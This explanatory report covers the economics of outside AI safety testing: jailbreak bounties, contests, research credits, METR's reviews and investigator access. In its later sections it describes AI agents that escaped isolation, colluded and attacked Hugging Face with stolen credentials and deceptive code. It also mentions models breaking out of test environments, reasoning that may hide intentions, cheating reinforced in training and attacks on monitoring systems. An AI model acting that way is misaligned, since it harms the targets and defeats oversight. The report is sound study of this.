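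When only the first success wins the full award, a tester who finds a different method a day later may get nothing, even though the developer has learned of a second vulnerability. Under its terms, Anthropic also rewards the second tester if the method is new. But Anthropic judges novelty and harm by its own criteria, and a tester who disagrees has little recourse.

Awards for this work have risen quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in its first bounty on these safeguards, then up to $25,000 in the round announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It now offers up to $35,000. We can't tell from the sums alone whether awards rose because the safeguards became harder to beat, because companies have more at stake as models improve, or because they are competing for the same few hundred specialists.

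Testers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to enter either biology programme. OpenAI asks for an applicant's name, affiliation and experience, and under its spring rules the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and they belong to it, but they need its express permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic gives them free use of a model with its current safeguards in return for their work, and it may keep, use and publish whatever they submit.

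The companies have good reason to keep a working biology jailbreak secret. Secrecy is harder to justify once the jailbreak is fixed, because a method that worked on Claude may also work on another company's model, and the person who found it can't warn that company unless Anthropic agrees.

### Prize contests

A contest is like a bounty with a deadline, a scoreboard and a fixed sum for the winners. Anthropic ran one in February 2025 to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Entrants had to get Claude to answer a forbidden question about chemical weapons at each of eight levels. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people entered and spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours.

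The contest began without prize money. On its third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so afterward. Anthropic paid $55,000 in all, nearly twice the $30,000 it had offered, because it also rewarded the two entrants who passed every level but didn't qualify for a prize.

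This works out to about $15 per hour worked, though about 335 of the 339 entrants received nothing. At the $100 an hour that GPT-4's testers reported, the same hours would have cost $370,000.

The successes came late enough that if Anthropic had closed the contest after five days, it could have announced that hundreds of people had failed to get through. Its earlier bounty did end that way, after 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype was a harder target than the contest version because it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. But even thousands of hours without a success don't rule out one the following week.

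#### What a single prize buys

Suppose 100 people each spend 30 hours on a contest with a single prize of $25,000. The average pay is $250 each, or about $8.33 an hour, but 99 of them receive nothing.

The contest is a bargain for the developer. At $100 an hour, $25,000 would pay for 250 hours of testing, or about 30 hours each from eight people. Through the contest, the developer gets twelve times as many hours from people with very different habits and ideas, and keeps the money if none of them succeeds.

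The contest is a worse deal for specialists. One who could earn $84 an hour through a vendor gives up $2,520 by spending 30 hours on it. To break even on average, the specialist needs about a one in ten chance of winning, while the average entrant's chance is at most one in a hundred. People who think they are far better than the other entrants will still enter for the money, but for most others the money alone can't justify the time.

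The rules also affect how people search. Because only one person wins, entrants do best to try quick ideas first and stop when those fail. A method that needs three months of study is a poor bet when somebody else may win next week. Entrants also have no reason to look for problems the rules don't cover. An entrant who notices that the model gives subtly wrong medical advice gains nothing by investigating it.

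Perhaps the biggest loss is the reports that nobody writes. Suppose one of the 99 spent 30 hours searching carefully for one kind of weakness and found none. The developer would like to know what this person tried, since a claim that the safeguards are strong depends on how thoroughly people have looked. The contest pays nothing for that information, so the entrant doesn't write it up. A developer can recover some of it by logging the attempts, as Anthropic did when it counted entrants' hours and conversations. The logs show how much people tried, but they are a poor substitute for an expert's explanation of what the attempts ruled out.

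Defenders of bounties and contests reply that these reach people whom no company would think to hire. OpenAI can invite a well-known virologist to join a project, but an open contest also gives a chance to a talented student it has never heard of, and the developer can judge the result without a CV. Reaching such people also matters for safety, because a real attacker may not have a CV that a recruiter would notice.

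The defenders also say that many entrants aren't there mainly for the money. The first days of Anthropic's contest support this, because people tried to beat the safeguards before there was any prize. In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which handled the rewards, describes the company's researchers as driven by curiosity and the pursuit of flaws that others miss. HackerOne makes money from such programmes, so it has a commercial reason to say this. Still, people in many fields practise difficult skills for fun, and a public win can lead to a job. People who enter for those reasons haven't wasted their 30 hours if they lose.

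This reply is more convincing for an open contest than for the private bounties that now carry the larger awards. Anthropic published the names of its contest winners, so they could show an employer that they had won. Members of its current programme can say they took part but can't describe a successful jailbreak without permission. A student with no affiliation or record can also enter an open contest, but may not get through the application for a private bounty. There is a case for screening testers in biology, because they are trying to obtain information that could help someone build a weapon.

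Developers could combine a bounty with a modest fee. For instance, a company could pay each accepted tester for their first 20 hours, require a short report on what they tried, and add an award if they succeed. At $100 an hour, 50 testers would cost $100,000 before any awards. That is much more than a single prize, but the company would also get 50 reports of where the model resisted attempts to break it.

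### Volunteers at DEF CON

The largest public red-teaming exercise of 2023 offered participants no fee. In August, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas, took turns trying to make language models misbehave. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI provided the models, and the data company Scale AI provided the platform. Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence helped organise the event, and the White House supported it.

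Each turn lasted 50 minutes. If everyone took one turn, the participants gave more than 1,800 hours, worth over $180,000 at the rate OpenAI had paid for testing GPT-4. The companies paid to run the models, and the volunteers paid their own way to a convention that most would probably have attended anyway.

An event like this brings in people who would never apply to a red-teaming programme, and it shows the public how the work is done. Fifty minutes is enough time to find a false statement or a biased answer, but far too little to check whether a model can help with a laboratory procedure that takes a specialist days to assess. Volunteers also do work that takes days, mostly in universities, where a salary or grant has to cover their time. Legal protection matters more for that work than at an event the companies have joined.

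## Which work is unpaid, and who bears its cost?

In this section, "unpaid" work is work for which the developer pays no fee. When a professor spends a month testing a chatbot unpaid, a university or research funder usually covers the professor's salary. This arrangement is common in academic tests of models already on sale, expert comment on developers' draft policies and risk reports, and peer review of papers that developers' staff submit to conferences.

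Some outside researchers turn down fees from AI developers. METR does so to protect its independence, and it can afford to because donors pay its staff. Other researchers are never offered a fee. A doctoral student who spends the spring looking for ways to misuse a model, for example, may have nobody to cover the bill if the work costs more than expected.

### Academic tests of released models

Developers rarely commission academic research on their products, so researchers start it themselves and buy access like any other customer. Universities, public grants and student stipends pay for the researchers' time. The researchers get a paper, the public learns something about a product it uses, and the developer may learn for free about a fault it would otherwise have paid someone to find.

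That time usually costs more than using the model. Suppose a small team wants to know how often a model's safeguards fail in long conversations, and plans 5,000 test runs. In each run the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the table assumes $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. It also assumes 200 hours of work at $75 an hour.

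| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model reads | 500 million at $4 per million | $2,000 |
| Tokens the model writes | 50 million at $20 per million | $1,000 |
| Researchers' time | 200 hours at $75 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $18,000 |

A $1,000 credit would pay for a third of the model use but less than 6% of the whole study. Even if the developer let the team use the model for free, the team would still need $15,000 for the study's other costs.

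The balance changes when a test consists of long tasks that the model works through on its own. In the UK AISI test on simulated computer networks, the larger budget was 100 million tokens per attempt. At the prices above, an attempt that used the full budget would cost at least $400, so $1,000 would buy at most two. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail both attempts 64% of the time, and the team would learn almost nothing about how dangerous it is.

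### Credits, early access and grants

A researcher can usually get no more than $1,000. OpenAI offers up to that amount in API credits for studies of responsible deployment, risks and effects on society. The credits expire after 12 months, and OpenAI won't extend or renew them. Nonprofits and researchers with an active affiliation to an academic or other research organisation may apply, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic awards $1,000 for work on safety and alignment, and more in "rare special cases", according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

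Neither programme covers unreleased models, and both take time. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and may need another four weeks to deliver the credits, so a student who just misses a deadline could wait about four months. By then OpenAI may have replaced the model the student wanted to test. Anthropic decides monthly, but it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to the people it rejects. It says applicants can buy credits in the meantime, but that is little help to those who applied because they couldn't afford them.

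Credits also work only on the models of the company that gives them, so a team that wants to compare four developers' models needs four sources of support. A finding about one company's safeguards is much more useful when readers can see how other companies' safeguards performed.

A university can cover a small part of the shortfall. The University of Oxford offers its researchers up to $50 of OpenAI use over six months to explore an idea, and projects that need more have to buy it. In the example above, $50 would pay for about 83 of the 5,000 runs.

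OpenAI's largest offer to academics, by number of people, is meant to help scientists and mathematicians make discoveries rather than support safety research. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the company will give 100,000 researchers free use of its most advanced models through 2027, and each can invite four collaborators from the same institution. Safety researchers who get in could use ChatGPT to write code or analyse results, but a study with thousands of automated runs would normally need the programming interface, which API credits pay for.

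Unlike credits, early access addresses the problem that academics normally see a model only after everyone else does. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited researchers to try its next frontier models, build new tests and demonstrate dangerous abilities. It offered them use of the models and mentioned no fee. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing, so participants were doing exploratory research for the company in addition to the testing it had already arranged.

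Grants are the only form of help that can pay a salary. Anthropic has put $5 million into a programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, for example when someone in distress talks to a chatbot over many days. The programme offers money, model access and technical support to people who build tests that any developer can use. Initial applications were due by 21 September, and Anthropic planned to tell applicants by 5 October whether it wanted a full proposal.

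If every project cost $18,000, like the one above, $5 million would pay for 277. The real number will probably be much smaller, because Anthropic wants clinicians to help design the tests and experts to check the scoring. Its announcement gives no maximum for a single grant.

Grantees work independently and must publish their tests as open-source projects. Anthropic published guidance on what it considers a rigorous test, including the sensible requirement that tests penalise a model for refusing too much as well as for complying too readily. Anthropic also chose the subject, so a researcher who is more worried about another danger, such as how the company trains its models, has to look for money elsewhere.

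Fellowships can cover living costs too. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays a stipend and computing costs, which may be the best offer available to a young researcher. The program is closer to a temporary research job than to outside testing, because mentors from the company work with the fellows and help shape their projects.

### Account bans and legal risk

Researchers who accept Anthropic's credits must still follow its usage policy, even when red-teaming. Anthropic's enforcement staff act once an organisation's prompts break the policy often enough to reach a threshold. Research on getting past safeguards consists largely of such prompts, so doing it properly may get the account suspended. Anthropic also advises research programmes with many members to share a single account, so one student's jailbreak tests could interrupt colleagues' work on harmless topics.

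OpenAI's terms are similar. Researchers who receive its credits must still follow its usage policies, and they can appeal through the help centre if they think it has suspended them by mistake.

If the developer suspended the team's account after 3,000 of the 5,000 runs in the example, the team would have spent $1,800 on incomplete results. It couldn't go back to check a surprising answer, and opening a second account to finish the job might break the terms again. Researchers who know this may choose a safer topic, and there is no way to count how many studies they decide against.

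Anthropic makes two exceptions. An employee who already works closely with an outside researcher can ask the company to exempt that researcher. People who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the company's permission to publish a jailbreak. Researchers with no connection to Anthropic get the least protection, although readers would have the most reason to trust their findings.

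The companies have reason to be careful about exempting applicants from the usage policy, because someone with bad intentions would want that exemption too, and a university address doesn't prove good faith. Checking each applicant would take staff time, and Anthropic says it limits the programme's terms to keep a free, high-volume service sustainable.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI developers make two promises to outside researchers. The legal promise was not to sue people who did safety research in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. The technical promise was not to suspend their accounts for that research. To keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, and that researchers should have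 a transparent way to appeal.

The legal promise matters because breaking a company's terms of service can lead to a lawsuit, and in the United States researchers also worry about laws against unauthorised access to computers. Even if a company never sues, a university's lawyers have to consider that it might, and a student can't easily pay for a defence. Account suspensions are a more common risk, since a company can impose them without going to court.

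*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for sending each report to every company it affects. The shared system would save a lot of repeated work. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models now has to find five reporting channels and follow five sets of rules, and gets no pay for the extra hours unless a bounty covers the flaw.

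Developers have adopted parts of these proposals, mainly through their bounty programmes and OpenAI's promise not to pursue people who test within its rules. But these programmes protect people who look for the problems the company wants found. The terms for research credits show that neither company gives ordinary academic red-teamers the general protection from suspension that Longpre and colleagues asked for. Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours in January 2026.

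### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports at Anthropic's request, and METR's donors pay for the work. The reviews give Anthropic detailed criticism before publication and the public an outside opinion on arguments that depend partly on secret evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much work an outside review can involve. A small team started on 20 August 2025 with a draft that included the passages Anthropic planned to redact. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and then asked for more evidence on five points.

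One of these points was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone who checks its reasoning for warning signs. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

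METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what Anthropic's staff believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published on 28 October, and that person's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's. One interview is weak confirmation, though it is more than readers of the risk report alone have.

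An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

The next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about a month. METR (2026) asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Companies routinely pay consultants for this kind of editorial work.

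METR was more critical the third time. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Its main evidence that the model couldn't do this was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey on several grounds:

- The most reassuring answer that employees could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. Someone who ticked that box might have thought the chance was 1% or 49%.
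- The title and opening line told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold.
- Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk.

Anthropic had written that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use. METR's donors had therefore paid for both the review and some of the evidence that filled the gap in Anthropic's case.

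METR could say all this without risking a fee. But Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR accepted this because the two organizations were still piloting the process, and Anthropic didn't use the veto. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact only sensitive details, and the terms for its embedded team that autumn dropped the veto.

The published reviews give dates but not hours, so their cost can only be guessed. If three people worked half-time for the ten weeks of the first review, they spent 600 hours on it, which would cost $45,000 at $75 an hour. The true hourly cost is probably higher, since Barnes has said that METR needs people who could work at frontier developers and has to compete with those companies' fast-rising pay. When a developer raises salaries, it therefore becomes more expensive for METR's donors to have that developer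 checked.

The work has grown since. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one in October and one in November. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities both times. At $111 an hour, the top rate Mercor advertised for red-teamers, three 40-hour weeks from one person would cost $13,320.

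METR separately studied how fast Anthropic's models are improving, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Its main finding, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot". He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Donors who fund METR so that the public can learn about AI risk may also be paying for knowledge that only Anthropic and METR can use.

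### Comment on drafts and methods

Developers also ask experts for narrower advice, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss experiment. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI had limited the brief to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether to release the model. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. The difference is probably one recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable in a dangerous field.

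OpenAI used some of this advice in its experiment. For example, it followed METR's suggestion to train the model on laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes, to see whether the model could learn to spot them. METR's account of the work doesn't cover what the other outside reviewers received.

METR says it prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measurements of what its models can do, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. METR has also advised developers on writing such policies, and people other than the developers paid for that advice too.

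Outsiders also comment, unasked, on finished policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the third version of Anthropic's safety policy in detail and notes that Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports. Anyone can read this kind of commentary as soon as it is published, but it comes after the company has made its decisions.

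There is little public evidence of who comments on drafts unpaid because nobody offered a fee. OpenAI paid only some of its outside consultants before it began offering compensation to all its assessors, so some earlier consultants probably received no offer, but there is no public record of how many or whether they minded. An academic who comments on a policy draft for a former student now at Anthropic would probably leave no public record either. In 2025, a few METR employees gave similar informal feedback, as individuals, on early drafts of the sabotage report before the official review began.

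People who object to working unpaid may keep quiet because they have signed a confidentiality agreement or hope for early access to the next model. The lack of well-documented complaints is therefore poor evidence that everyone is content. It also does not show that developers exploit their advisers, since many experts are glad to spend a few hours on a policy that might prevent a disaster, and some would feel less free to criticise it if they were paid.

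### Peer review

At machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, the organisers, not the developers, recruit volunteers to review papers. The reviewers' employers or grants pay for their time. When a paper's authors work at an AI company, the company gets free criticism from specialists and, if the paper is accepted, scientific credibility. Readers benefit from a check that the authors didn't control.

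If four reviewers each spend six hours on a paper, including discussion with its authors, their time is worth $1,800 at $75 an hour. For a university this may be a fair exchange, because its own researchers also submit papers and need reviewers. Developers' staff also review, and some conferences require authors to do so. Universities subsidise companies overall if company researchers review fewer papers than they submit, but there is little public evidence on whether they do.

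Peer review is also a limited safety check. Reviewers usually work from the paper and its supplementary material, and they can't rerun an experiment on a model that only the company has. They can reject the paper, but they have no say over the model's release, which may happen months before they finish. Release decisions depend more directly on system cards and risk reports, which companies usually publish on their own websites without conference review. A developer that wants one of these checked before publication has to find its own reviewer, which in the best-documented cases has been METR.

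## Is outside testing short of money, time or access?

Outside testing is underfunded if testers have too little money for their task. The same sum can be ample for one task and far too small for another, so the size of a budget alone doesn't show whether testing is underfunded.

Biology tests vary widely in how long they take. Putting an existing set of written questions to a new model takes a few days. In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site tested a harder question, whether a beginner with an AI model could do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. One of the people who ran the trial describes it in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). The team randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups practised basic laboratory tasks for eight weeks, such as those used to reconstruct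 a virus from its genetic sequence. The models seemed to help with individual steps but made no significant difference to success across the three core tasks together.

This surprised most of the experts, because OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies could once cite a model's poor score on written questions as evidence that it wasn't dangerous. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so that evidence is usually no longer available, and the trial suggests that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous. Evaluators increasingly need slower and more expensive studies to find out whether it is.

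### Money

The trial cost $1.9 million. Its co-organiser argues that cost isn't the main obstacle to running more trials, since two leading sets of biology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build. Most of a trial's costs are also fixed, so once a team has recruited participants it can add another model fairly cheaply. *Five lessons* proposes perhaps two trials a year, which would cost $3.8 million at the same price. The $71 million that donors promised METR in six months of 2026 would pay for 37 trials, although METR raised that money for other work.

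But each trial covers only one danger. A study of whether AI helps a team of experts design a new weapon would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success in original research is harder to define. So the price of the novice trial is a poor guide to the cost of checking every serious risk.

AI companies could afford a lot of outside testing. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year each. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. On those figures, Anthropic's yearly investment would be about 0.3% of its annualised revenue.

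The $1 billion is for AI safety in general, and neither company has said how much of it will go to outside evaluation. If a tenth did, that would be $20 million a year, or about 0.03% of revenue. That is close to the $24 million a year that METR would receive if its donors paid their $71 million evenly over three years. The revenue figure is an unaudited run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. Because Anthropic has grown so fast, its sales over the previous 12 months were probably well below $65 billion, which would make the share somewhat higher.

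Even an exact ratio would only show what Anthropic can afford. The cost of checking a model depends on how many questions need answers and how hard they are, not on how many people subscribe. A company could cover everything important by spending 0.3% of its revenue on outside tests, and could still miss it after spending 5% on the wrong ones. To judge whether a developer spends enough, we would need its budget for outside testing and some idea of which tests it turned down. No public figure exists for any large developer's annual spending on outside testing.

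### People and testing time

*Five lessons* names talent as the main barrier, especially people who can run complicated operations well. Before the Active Site trial could begin, the team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and find participants. Four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. Even if a donor doubled the next trial's budget, the trial would still have to wait until someone assembled a team that knew how to run it.

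METR has a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at between 21 and 50 at the start of 2026. METR's list of its work for the second half of the year includes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report and three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR's president also gave written testimony to the US Senate, and two of its employees helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR has six people embedded at Anthropic and a project at OpenAI. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models broke out of test environments.

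The six people at Anthropic alone would make up 12% of a staff of 50, or 29% of a staff of 21. METR has probably hired since January, and its new donations should help it hire more. But it competes for a small pool of people with other evaluators and with the developers, whose pay is rising. The field has a few hundred people, so some of METR's new researchers are likely to come from organisations that were already doing outside testing. Extra money helps the field as a whole only to the extent that it brings in or trains people who would otherwise do something else.

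Developers' release schedules also leave outside testers short of time. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, according to *Five lessons*, and developers launched four new frontier models in the time it took to run the biology trial. The test periods reported for GPT-5.5 and Astra were similar, ranging from four days to at most three weeks. The laboratory phase of the biology trial took eight weeks, longer than any of these periods.

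Money can partly make up for a shortage of time. A well-funded evaluator can keep tests ready to run, use more computers at once and put more people on the job. But money can't make cells grow faster or let a novice learn laboratory technique in a weekend. It also does little for a researcher who sees something strange on the last afternoon and needs a week to design a test to explain it.

*Five lessons* proposes that evaluators run these long trials on a separate timetable instead of trying to fit them between training and release. Each trial would cover several models, and the results would be used to check whether the quick tests given to each new model can be trusted. This depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model already on sale helps a would-be poisoner more than the quick tests suggested, the company can tighten the safeguards,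 though the risk will have been higher for a few months. It can't do that once thousands of people have downloaded the model's parameters.

Evaluators can also respond to a shortage by choosing a smaller task. METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation covers whether the model could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide, METR says the summary doesn't assess whether the model follows its intended goals and constraints. METR may have had good reasons for this choice, and there is no evidence that it left out the second question for lack of time. But an evaluator can have everything it needs for a narrow task while the question that most worries the public goes unanswered, so whether testing is underfunded depends partly on who sets the task.

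### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of what outside investigators had and what they lacked. In July 2026 OpenAI set a very large number of AI agents to work on hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they reconstructed these events over six days on OpenAI's premises.

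The three investigators had far more material than they could read in full during their time on site. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which turned out to contain more than 70,000 messages and files. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was only two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one. The investigators had about 144 working hours on site between them, enough to read one transcript and part of a second if they did nothing else.

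They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI gave the team free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 of API credits. The investigators' time on site would have cost about $16,000 at $111 an hour, the highest rate Mercor advertised for red-teamers. The credits were worth about 25 times that, although the investigators also spent time on the report elsewhere. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit. The team had enough computing only because the company it was investigating supplied it.

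The AI agents made mistakes that were hard to catch. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often buried the most important findings. The investigators found the analysis hard to check because the messages made little sense out of context.

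GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They are less confident in their account than they would be if the incident had been small enough for people to examine directly.

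More money for staff would have solved only part of the problem. At the pace above, ten people working full-time for three months could read about 52 transcripts, or 4% of the total. They could choose those transcripts well and check many more of the AI agents' claims, which would be a real improvement. But to investigate incidents of this size, an evaluator also needs much better tools for reading what AI agents write, and those have to be built before the investigation starts.

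Extra time clearly helped. On the first two of their three visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them overlapping with the earlier set. The investigators then tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, but because many transcripts had gaps, they believed they had a bit over 90% of that activity. They also learned only on the last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually the one that had been organising much of the work.

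The agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions for the investigation and left several matters out. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI added the seventh. The team did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how OpenAI carried out its own investigation. It also did not examine events after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and cut off its own researchers' access too.

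OpenAI's own report covered some of this. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a news digest from the research group MINT Lab, notes that OpenAI described increasing rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the model, and said that training had then reinforced the behaviour. This may be the most important fact for preventing another such incident, and OpenAI is the public's only source for it.

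A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive conditions. The reader wanted outsiders to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. Wijk and colleagues were more positive. They thanked OpenAI for bringing them in during its own inquiry and said its staff had been forthcoming. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth during a very busy period.

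The team produced a detailed report, which was 91 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), compared with 37 pages for OpenAI's own. The team had enough computing power, barely enough time and, by the end, most of the records relevant to the seven questions it had agreed to answer. To explain why the agents behaved as they did, it would have needed access to training records, which more money or time could not replace.

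### What access costs a developer

METR staff argued in about 2024 that METR's work was limited more by AI companies' willingness to share models and information than by its own capacity. They thought this was especially true of jobs that would take little of METR's time, such as commenting on a company's testing plan. They admitted that METR couldn't promise to be available at short notice to test every leading company's models thoroughly.

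Anthropic, by contrast, said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff. According to an unofficial account from someone who knew the project, Anthropic struggled to keep a model available to METR with the right access controls because it was rebuilding the system that ran its models. The same person said that both organisations kept changing the people responsible for the work.

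These claims are compatible. Giving outsiders access takes engineers away from other work, and a company that is rebuilding its systems may not want to spare them. But part of the cost is initial setup, so access should cost less the second time, and the expense is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The company's willingness to divert engineers probably matters more than its ability to pay them.

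METR has since gained much more access. For a study of risks across the industry, it worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Its embedded team at Anthropic now sees even more, so METR may be limited there mainly by how many researchers it can spare. At OpenAI, access is still the tighter limit. METR proposed in October that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee, Mother Jones reports, but OpenAI agreed to something narrower. Evaluators that have worked with a developer for less time than METR mostly have even less access.

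Better access could also relieve the shortage of time. In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outsiders assess a model's training while it is under way. According to MINT Lab, the proposal has three levels of access: saved versions of the model from during training, the training data and records, and the decisions the developer made when it saw warning signs. Apollo argues that such an assessment would never delay a release because it would run alongside the training.

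Apollo has tried the first level on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario involving breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader over the developer 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo acknowledges that sharing models' raw reasoning in bulk could expose trade secrets, and suggests that evaluators work on machines the developer controls.

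### A test that Google couldn't read

A pilot in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of where the cost of access comes from. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI wanted to test a Google model without letting Google see the questions. Normally an evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to keep them. Developers almost never hand over the model instead, because anyone with a copy of its parameters can run it without permission.

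AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a section of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each side first approved the code that would run there. An owner could hide code that contained trade secrets, but hidden code could use only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out. The hardware then produced a signed record of the code it had loaded, and the encrypted model and questions went in. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google's researchers explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that this matters most for sensitive tests, such as those on hacking or run by governments.

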